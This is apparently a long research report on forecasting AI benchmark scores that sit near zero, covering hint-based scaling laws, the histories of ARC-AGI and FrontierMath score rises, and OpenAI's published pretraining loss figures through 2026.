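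| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 26% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.6% | 4.5% | 26% | 72% |
| 10²² FLOP | 4.5% | 26% | 72% | 95% |

Without hints, the smallest model's score of 0.1% is indistinguishable from zero on most tests. The three models' scores with hints show that a tenfold larger model does as well without a hint as the smaller one does at H = 0.25, so a model with 10²³ FLOP should score 26% without a hint.

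Van Adrichem and colleagues express this pattern in a formula they call the floored sigmoid law:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- C is the scale of the model, measured as the base-10 logarithm of its training compute or its number of parameters.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- L and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve for accuracy. L does not stand for loss here. A can be below 100%.
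- F is the floor, the score that models get before the rise begins.
- β₁ and β₂ determine how much scale and hints help, and β₃ shifts the whole curve.

Increasing H by one has the same effect as increasing C by β₂/β₁. In the example, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, so increasing H by one has the same effect as increasing compute by four orders of magnitude. To make a forecast, researchers fit the formula to the small models' results at every hint level, then use it to calculate a larger model's accuracy at H = 0.

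### How well hinted forecasts work

The main test uses Delphi, the series of base models whose GSM8K scores stay at the floor until 10²² FLOP. The models span twelve levels of compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%, so the hints revealed differences that the ordinary scores had hidden.

For their longest forecasts, van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta, as the teacher. The teacher had the full solution in its prompt. They fitted a curve to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP and used it to predict the score of the largest model, which had a thousand times more compute. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too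 low. Across nine forecasts from different sets of smaller models, this method was off by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at most.

They also tested families of post-trained models on AIME and HLE, using the average of the truncation and masking forecasts. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In 17 of 19 comparisons, this average predicted the largest model's score more accurately than the ordinary law did.

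The ordinary law is a weak baseline, though, because almost any S-shaped curve fits a series of scores near zero. It predicted from the two smallest models that the largest Qwen2.5 model would score nearly 100% on AIME. The true score was 12%, so a forecast of zero would have been much closer. The hinted forecast missed by only 3 points.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also compared hints with some alternatives. Treating extra attempts as a kind of hint generally gave better forecasts than the ordinary law but worse ones than truncation and masking combined. Forecasting the loss on worked solutions and then converting it into a score predicted an almost flat line at zero on Delphi, because the loss at which the score would start to rise couldn't be determined from the small models.

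Researchers can fill that gap with scores from stronger models that others have already trained. The relationship between loss and score can then be fitted well, but small errors in the forecast loss still cause large errors in the forecast score. A developer training the most capable model yet would have no stronger models to use.

### Where hinted forecasts fail

The accuracy on Delphi depended on repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three runs at each level of compute below 10²³ FLOP. With only one run per level, as in the original series, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Developers could reduce this error by repeating the small runs at the bottom of a scaling ladder.

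Truncation and masking were less reliable on their own. On Delphi, beyond a tenfold increase in compute, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts were much too high. The average worked well because the errors were in opposite directions, which they may not be on another benchmark.

Weak models may also be unable to use a hint. With truncation, Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when they were given the whole solution except the answer. Logit mixing avoids this problem, but it needs a suitable teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the model being tested.

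Logit mixing also went wrong on Qwen2.5, where smaller models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models' logits differed less between tokens, so the teacher's logits determined the chosen token more often. Adjusting the teacher's logits for each model to account for this reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose this correction after seeing the problem.

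Some ways of making a benchmark easier provide no information. If testers give models the correct answer on 30% of the problems, every model that scored zero before now scores 30%, however close it was to solving them. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that any hint whose effect depends only on a model's original score is equally uninformative. A useful hint has to leave part of the problem for the model to solve.

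The choice of test cases also favours the method. In their main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues excluded every combination of model family and benchmark in which all the models scored zero, because they considered the forecast trivial. These cases are the most important ones for near-zero benchmarks, because they would show whether the method predicts a rise that does not happen.

### What about a benchmark that nobody can solve?

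Each method needs something that an unsolved benchmark may not provide:

| Method | What it needs | Longest forecast tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's HumanEval forecast | At least one success on every problem by every small model | 1,000 times the compute |
| PassUntil | Some successes within about 100,000 attempts, and cheap grading | About 2.6 times |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, and small models that score above the floor after fine-tuning | 4 times |
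| Proxy metrics | Worked solutions, and scores from early in training | 18 times, within one training run |
| Hints | Worked solutions, and in some cases a stronger teacher | 5,600 times |

Only OpenAI's method and hints have succeeded over increases as large as the 10- to 300-fold increase that developers will probably make by 2030. In both cases, the largest model tested was far weaker than today's best models.

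Hints could work on a benchmark that people can solve and models can't. On ProgramBench, for example, the original program's source code could serve as the worked solution. Testers could give a model part of the code and run the hidden tests on the finished program. For office or legal tasks, the experts who wrote the tasks could also write the solutions, though grading would cost more. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest starting an AI agent partway through a successful attempt, and mention concurrent work that does this to rank base models on coding tasks.

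FrontierMath Erdős is much harder to forecast because GPT-6 Astra solved only two of its 68 conjectures, too few to fit a trend. Van Adrichem and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem on HLE. They used only questions for which they could generate a correct solution with an existing frontier model, so their test excluded questions that were too hard for that model.

Sampling doesn't need a known proof, and a computer can check each attempt in Lean, but it would be very expensive. If each attempt cost $300, the amount Adamczewski and Bloom allowed per problem, 100,000 attempts would cost $30 million for one conjecture and about $2 billion for all 68. Smaller models would make each attempt cheaper, but they might never succeed.

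Researchers could instead use conjectures that mathematicians have recently proved. They would have to make sure the proofs were not in the training text, and the solved conjectures might be easier than the open ones. A hint might also give away the hardest part. If a proof depends on one unusual idea in its first few lines, a model that can finish the proof after seeing those lines may be no closer to finding the idea itself.

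Even where the methods work, they are better at estimating when a score will rise than whether it will. In PassUntil's formula, the success rate always approaches 100% as models grow. The formula of Snell and colleagues includes a loss at which the rise begins, and the floored sigmoid law implies that enough scale can replace any hint. If pretraining could never teach a necessary skill, these formulas might still predict when the score would rise. A forecast that the rise needs a million times more compute would be fairly clear evidence against a rise by 2030, but a forecast of 50 times more would depend heavily on the assumption that pretraining can teach the skills needed.

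An error of 4.3 points is small next to Delphi's 25.9%, but it is too large for us to know whether a benchmark with a forecast of 8% will pass the 10% that counts as movement.

Outsiders also lack suitable models to test. Of the five model families van Adrichem and colleagues used, only Delphi is a scaling ladder trained with a single recipe. Its largest model used about 1/3,000 of the compute Nesov estimates for GPT-4.5. A forecast for today's near-zero benchmarks would need a ladder that reaches much closer to the frontier, which only a few companies can afford to train.

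## What moved earlier benchmarks off zero?

Some benchmarks have gone from near zero to high scores, and their histories give outsiders some evidence about what pretraining contributed. Scores may have risen because developers used more pretraining, different post-training, more test-time compute or better software around the model. Most of the rises came with a new model, for which developers had changed several of these at once, so the clearest evidence comes from cases where the model stayed the same and something else changed.

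### ARC-AGI-1: a thousand times more pretraining

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) gives the example of a green line that must grow until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if the grid's size and every cell's colour are right, so random guessing scores zero.

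The puzzles require no specialist knowledge and no language. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report. Language models that answer without extended reasoning did far worse:

| Model | Estimated pretraining compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Near 0% |
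| GPT-4o (2024) | Unknown | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Unknown | 14% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.5% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.3% |

The compute figures follow from the earlier estimates. The scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results up to GPT-4o and concludes that training bigger versions of the same models on more data "is not enough". Claude's score is from *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Grok 3's is from *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, and GPT-4.5's is from ARC Prize (2025).

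Chollet and colleagues write that developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI-1 scores "hovered around 34%". That 34% was the best score by any system, including programs built specially for the puzzles, so it doesn't measure what pretraining did for language models. The factor of 10,000 also looks too high. By this report's estimates, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and even GPT-4.5, released in 2025, used only about 1,000 times as much.

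It is more defensible to say that a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute accompanied a rise from 0% to between 5% and 10%. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet regards GPT-4.5's result as clear evidence that more pretraining alone does not produce flexible intelligence. Yet GPT-4.5's score of 10.3% is just high enough to count as movement by the thresholds set at the beginning. The result is borderline, because a test of about 100 puzzles has a sampling error of around 6 points either way and Grok 3 scored below 10% with similar compute.

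Most of the gain also came late. The first 70-fold increase in compute, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, barely raised scores, and the next 15-fold increase raised them by 5 to 10 points. Either all-or-nothing grading or better post-training would produce this acceleration. The series ended before anyone could tell the two explanations apart, because developers turned to models that reason before answering.

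None of these scores fits either reading of "alone" exactly. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, "Base LLM" means a general-purpose model that answers in a single pass without extended reasoning. Such a model has normally had post-training, so it is not a base model in the sense used here. Developers also changed their post-training between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5.

### The same model with thousands of attempts

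In 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score on ARC Prize's puzzles without retraining the model. For each puzzle, he had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs that might carry out the hidden rule, then ran them all on the example pairs to see which produced the right grids. This method scored 43% on ARC Prize's semi-private test, a set of 100 puzzles that only a few outside companies may have seen, compared with 5% for GPT-4o alone. On the public test, ARC Prize lists 42% for Greenblatt's method and 9% for GPT-4o alone.

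Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. Going from one program to 2,048 takes 11 doublings, so if a single program had scored 5%, each doubling would have added about 3.5 points.

Pretraining and post-training were fixed in this comparison, so the 38-point gain came entirely from test-time compute and the software that checked the programs. That gain is several times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5.

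GPT-4o's training still mattered, because the model had to write a correct program at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in 2,048 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁴⁸:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 2,048 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 87% |

Models with these three success rates would all appear to score zero on an ordinary test with one attempt per puzzle, but their scores would differ widely with 2,048 attempts. If more pretraining raised the success rate per attempt from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would lift the score from 2% to 19% on the fixed-recipe reading, as long as the recipe already included many attempts and a way to check them.

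The model seems to have contributed a lot, because GPT-4o's guesses were much better than random ones. The winner of the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, scored 20% with a program that searched for rules, and that year's entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force. ARC Prize estimates that beating the benchmark by brute force would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. GPT-4o solved close to half of the puzzles with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

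### o3 learned to reason before answering

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its o1 and o3 models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. An early version of o1 scored 18% on the semi-private test in September 2024. Three months later, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 172 times as much compute.

The last 12 points therefore came from test-time compute. The causes of the jump to 75.7% are harder to separate, because o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle even with six samples, and OpenAI had also trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at medium reasoning effort.

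ARC Prize claims that no amount of extra compute for GPT-4 would have produced o3's results. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. ARC Prize also says its account of how o3 works is speculative, since OpenAI has not published the details.

Two xAI models allow a rough comparison of the effects of size and reasoning. Grok 3, which answered without extended reasoning, scored 5.5%, while the much smaller Grok 3 Mini scored 16.5% at its low reasoning setting. Both cost about one cent per puzzle. The two may also have differed in their training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

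### Solving puzzles without any pretraining

Liao and Gu removed pretraining altogether. Their system, CompressARC, is a neural network with only 76,000 parameters. It starts afresh on every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, in about 20 minutes. The method looks for the shortest description of the puzzle:

1. The network turns a set of random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer.
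2. Training adjusts the network and the random numbers to reproduce the known grids, with a penalty for every error and for every extra bit of information stored in the numbers.
3. No penalty applies to the missing grid, so the network fills it in according to whatever compact pattern it has found in the others.

For example, if "move every object one cell to the right" describes all the known grids, storing that pattern takes less information than storing each grid separately, and applying the pattern also produces the answer.

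CompressARC solves 20% of the public test puzzles, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But Liao and Gu supplied much of the knowledge that pretraining might otherwise have provided. They designed the network so that swapping colours or rotating the grids doesn't change how it works, and they used the training puzzles to improve the design. A standard image network that also learned from one puzzle at a time solved only 0.75%.

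CompressARC shows that a model can score above zero on ARC-AGI-1 without any pretraining. The result is weak evidence about benchmarks that depend on knowledge, because Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to require almost none. Finding the conflicting clauses in a contract, for example, takes more knowledge of law than anyone could learn from that contract alone.

### ARC-AGI-2: from noise to over 90%

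ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several interacting rules or require a sequence of steps. ARC Prize removed every puzzle that simple search had solved in 2020, and at least two people solved each remaining puzzle within two attempts.

Models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.0% on the new puzzles. Each test set has 120 puzzles, so a zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.5%. A thousandfold increase in pretraining had raised GPT models' scores from 0% to 10.3% on the older puzzles but had no visible effect on the new ones.

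Reasoning models did little better at first. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% at medium effort. Chollet and colleagues don't generally treat scores under 5% as meaningful, because a model can get a few puzzles right by accident. o3-mini's scores at high effort, 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in the May one, support this. In June, Claude Opus 4 reached 8.6% with up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning.

New methods raised the scores of much smaller systems further. The ARChitects, a contest team, scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2 with their 2024 system. Their 2025 system, which used a different kind of language model that repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 16.53%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Another team, MindsAI, scored 12.64% with a system that fine-tunes itself on the examples in each puzzle before answering. The contest allowed each submission only about $50 of computing and no access to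 outside models, so neither team could have run a frontier model.

By 2026, the best reported scores were over 90%. The leading models reason at length before answering, but their developers had also changed the base models, post-training and reasoning budgets since o3, so pretraining may have contributed a lot or very little. Testing the same models with reasoning switched off would help separate the causes, and ARC Prize has published such a score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

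### ARC-AGI-3: how software can hide an ability

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

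The low scores seemed to reflect a lack of ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined recorded games by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often understood what a single action did but not the general rule. They also mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew from training. Sometimes they completed a level without learning from it how the game worked.

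OpenAI later found that the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, could cause part of the problem. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly.

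OpenAI changed both settings, so that its harness kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it excludes such settings from its official scores so that models from different companies compete on equal terms.

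In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
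| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, the choice of harness alone changes the score by 80 points. Reasoning effort greatly affects scores with the Standard harness but hardly affects them with the Provider Adapter. One likely explanation is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo it, which a larger budget allows. The effects of software and test-time compute therefore overlap, so we can't simply add them.

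The harness doesn't explain most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's and GPT-6 Astra's scores. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 7.8% against 99.9%, mixes the two harnesses. But a large gap remains when both models keep their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private ones, which had been harder for GPT-5.6 Sol.

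The model itself must therefore have improved a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, so the announcement doesn't show how much each contributed.

The scores with reasoning effort set to "none" are the nearest thing here to a test of pretraining. Even on the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2%, about 70 times the best score when the benchmark launched, which came from a reasoning model. But Astra had still been through post-training, and it could write notes between actions, which it may have used to reason. The costs fit that explanation, since the Standard run cost $49,791 without reasoning and only $26,098 at maximum effort. The model apparently still used a lot of test-time compute with reasoning off, which may also be why it scored higher than at low effort.

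### FrontierMath Tier 4: a rise on a corrected test

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

Epoch corrected the problem set between the two tests, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. But errors in the original set can't account for most of the rise. Even if half of the original problems had been faulty, and every problem the first model solved was a sound one, it would have solved only about 10% of the sound problems.

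Nobody has published a breakdown of the causes. Reinforcement learning is a plausible one, because it works well when a computer can check the final answer, as it did for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 on competition mathematics. Research-level problems are much harder than competition ones, and a better base model may also have been necessary for the first successes.

### Which causes are documented?

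In this table, a cause counts as documented if someone compared results before and after a known change. It counts as inferred if several things changed together or the developer did not publish enough to separate their effects.

| Rise | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 0% to 10.3% (GPT-3 to GPT-4.5) | About 1,000 times more pretraining compute, along with data and post-training | Inferred |
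| ARC-AGI-1, 5% to 43% (GPT-4o) | 2,048 programs per puzzle, with automatic checking | Documented |
| ARC-AGI-1, 18% to 75.7% (o1-preview to o3-preview) | Reasoning training, practice on similar puzzles and test-time compute | Inferred |
| ARC-AGI-1, 75.7% to 87.5% (o3-preview) | About 172 times more test-time compute | Documented |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2.5% to 16.5% (the ARChitects) | A different model design and repeated revision of answers | Documented, but not one change at a time |
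| ARC-AGI-2, 3% to over 90% | New models with new post-training and more reasoning | Inferred |
| ARC-AGI-3, 13.3% to 38.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Two software settings | Documented |
| ARC-AGI-3, 7.8% to 62.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra) | A new model with changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning | Inferred |
| ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% to 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | Software that preserves reasoning | Documented |
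| FrontierMath Tier 4, 5% to 97.6% | New models, probably with more reinforcement learning and test-time compute | Inferred |

More pretraining is not a documented cause of any of these rises, but its contribution was not necessarily small, because it is by far the hardest cause to isolate. Anyone with access to a model can test the effect of different software or more attempts. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain a second frontier model with less compute and then apply the same post-training. No company has published the result of such a test.

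However, large gains don't require a larger pretraining run. On both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, changes in test-time compute or software have raised the same model's score by 25 points or more.

### What is still near zero in late 2026?

A new benchmark often starts near zero because its creators want it to. ARC Prize studied where reasoning models failed and wrote puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 accordingly. FrontierMath Erdős contains only unsolved conjectures, so it leaves out any that a model had already proved. Low scores on such tests partly result from how people selected the tasks and don't show how far the models are from succeeding. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

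These histories are also a biased sample. ARC-AGI and FrontierMath attracted prizes, publicity and a lot of developer effort, and people remember them because the scores rose. Less famous benchmarks may have stayed flat, like many BIG-Bench tasks.

Four benchmarks introduced at the beginning were near zero, in whole or in part, at their latest reported scores:

| Benchmark | Latest reported result | Probable reason for the low score | Can a model check its own work? |
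|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% (GPT-6 Astra), 0% for four others | The model can't find a proof, or can't write it in Lean | Yes, if it can run Lean |
| ProgramBench | 0.5% (GPT-5.5) | Long tasks and all-or-nothing grading | Partly, by comparing its program with the original |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% of tasks with every criterion met | Many requirements and strict grading | Not automatically |
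| GDPx, law section | 0% for every model | Unclear | Not automatically |

The reasons in the table are inferences from how each test works. The last column matters because Greenblatt's method depended on automatic checking. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt.

The low score on FrontierMath Erdős is the closest to showing a lack of ability, because no mathematician had published a proof for the model to imitate. A budget of more than $300 per problem might still raise the score, since Lean can reliably reject false proofs. GPT-6 Astra proved two of the conjectures, so it's unlikely that the whole set is beyond current methods. But the conjectures differ widely in difficulty, and those two may have been the easiest.

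Strict grading on ProgramBench hides a lot of partial success. GPT-5.5 produced the first full solution at high reasoning effort, which suggests that test-time compute matters on this benchmark too. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the 0.5% score may already be out of date.

AA-Briefcase may be closer to rising than its 3% score suggests, because a moderate fall in the error rate on each criterion could have a large effect. If a task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met each one 84% of the time would satisfy all of them on 3% of tasks. At 90% per criterion, it would complete 12%, which is above the threshold for movement. These figures are only illustrative, since the number 20 is invented and real criteria are not independent. More pretraining could lower the error rate, and so could post-training on office work.

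The zero in the law section of GDPx is the hardest to interpret. The tasks are long, so a single mistake might spoil an otherwise good answer. SemiAnalysis blames safety filters for part of two models' weak results, but the filters can't explain why every model scored zero. Partial scores for each task would show whether the models nearly succeed or fail at the start, but the press accounts of GDPx don't include them.

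## What do OpenAI's published loss figures show?

In a post that OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Because these figures describe the models before any post-training, they help to separate the contribution of pretraining from other causes, which the benchmark histories don't do.

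### The series

The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of its training data. This table gives the values that Pachocki and others have described. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | About 0.99 | 37% |
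| GPT-4 (2023) | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | Close to GPT-4's | About 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft, 2026) | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Close to MAI-2 Base's | About 44% |
| The model behind OpenAI's first major mathematical results (2026) | About 0.76 | 47% |

The GPT-5.2 figure is thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported the MAI-2 Base result and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Microsoft used the same test with OpenAI's permission, and its model divides text into the same tokens, so the two companies' figures can be compared directly.

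Pachocki does not name the model with a loss of 0.76. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is probably about 0.76. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

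*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The change looks smaller against the average for the whole period. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. That average combines a quick drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with almost three years of little movement. The rate in 2026 is between two and three times that average.

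### Scores that rose while the loss was flat

OpenAI's benchmark scores rose a lot between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the two base models had similar losses. Its score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from near 0% with GPT-4 to 75.7% with the preview of o3. The length of tasks its models could complete with a 50% success rate grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If loss is a good measure of base model quality, better base models can't explain much of these gains. Most of the improvement probably came from post-training and test-time compute, as thezvi also concludes.

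The timing supports this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark scores for about a year, longer than any later model. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 and still active in 2026) that the best scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

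Only OpenAI's models sped up at that point. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that this was because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. The data for Anthropic are sparse and noisy, but if the suggestion is right, the same change in post-training had a similar effect at two companies about a year apart, which would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

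Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI hardly scaled up pretraining in those years, so the flat loss mostly reflects its choices and its shortage of chips. It doesn't mean that more pretraining compute would have failed to help. OpenAI may also have made progress that the loss doesn't show. If better methods let a smaller model reach GPT-4's loss, that model costs less per token, so a developer can afford to let it reason for longer.

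Pretraining may also have given models the ability that post-training then drew out. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 made good use of step-by-step reasoning, and this motivated OpenAI to build reasoning models. If he is right, the same reinforcement learning would have done much less for GPT-3.5. That is reasonable, but his post includes no experiment comparing the two models.

### GPT-4.5: a much larger run with modest gains

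GPT-4.5 is the exception to the flat stretch in loss. OpenAI released it in 2025, after a pretraining run that probably used about 15 times GPT-4's compute. According to thezvi, its loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So a much larger run did lower the loss, as the scaling laws predict.

The benchmark gains were small by comparison. GPT-4.5 scored just over 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on ARC-AGI-2. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4.5 (Preview)* lists it as a model without reasoning.

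Few other released models come as close as GPT-4.5 to a test of scale. OpenAI greatly increased pretraining but didn't add the reasoning training it was already using for o1. The result suggests that roughly ten times as much pretraining, with the older kind of post-training, can barely begin to raise the score on one benchmark and leave a harder one at zero. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't clean, because the two models' data and post-training also differed.

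It also leaves out reinforcement learning on a larger base model, the case that matters most for 2030. Developers now apply a lot of reinforcement learning to every leading model, and a larger base model might benefit more from it. There is a hint of this in GPT-5.5, which has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 and, with reasoning, became the first model to solve a ProgramBench task. To measure how much the larger base model adds, OpenAI would have to give GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 identical reasoning training and compare the results.

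### What caused the fall in 2026?

Pachocki attributes less of the fall to automation than to OpenAI's long-term investments in research and compute. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

gw offers a more detailed explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers continued to find improvements. Around March 2026, it finished the base model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI then had more computing capacity than it had been using for pretraining, so it could carry out several larger runs in quick succession. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three or four months.

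gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR's report for omitting it. It fits the other evidence well. It also implies that some of the fall was a one-time catch-up, so the rate seen in 2026 may not last.

Could the extra compute have produced the whole fall by itself? The answer depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which Pachocki says is unknown. Hoffmann's formula gives a rough idea. In that formula, each hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the reducible loss. If the same is true for code, these are the increases over GPT-4's compute that scaling alone would need:

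| Assumed irreducible loss | To reach 0.819 (MAI-2 Base) | To reach 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 times | 21 times |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 81 times |
| 0.7 | 44 times | 4,100 times |

By Nesov's estimates, the largest training system of 2026 could train a model with about 200 times GPT-4's compute. Scaling alone could therefore account for the fall if the irreducible loss is 0.6 or lower, but not if it is 0.7.

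Microsoft's model suggests that methods or data mattered as well. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes a model called MAI-Base-2, probably the same one, which Microsoft pretrained on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. With Nesov's assumptions about chip speed and use, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

16,000 chips × 3.3 million seconds × 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 40% ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

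That is about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute and a sixth of GPT-4.5's. Even with the lowest floor in the table, scaling alone would have needed at least 5 times GPT-4's compute to reach the same loss. If Microsoft used faster, less precise arithmetic, its compute could be twice the estimate, or 5 times GPT-4's. Even then, Microsoft needed less compute than scaling alone would have required with either of the higher floors.

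Better data is a likely reason. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of them. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using only 3.7 times the compute. Their largest runs used just 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they measured progress on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so the proportions may be different for frontier models.

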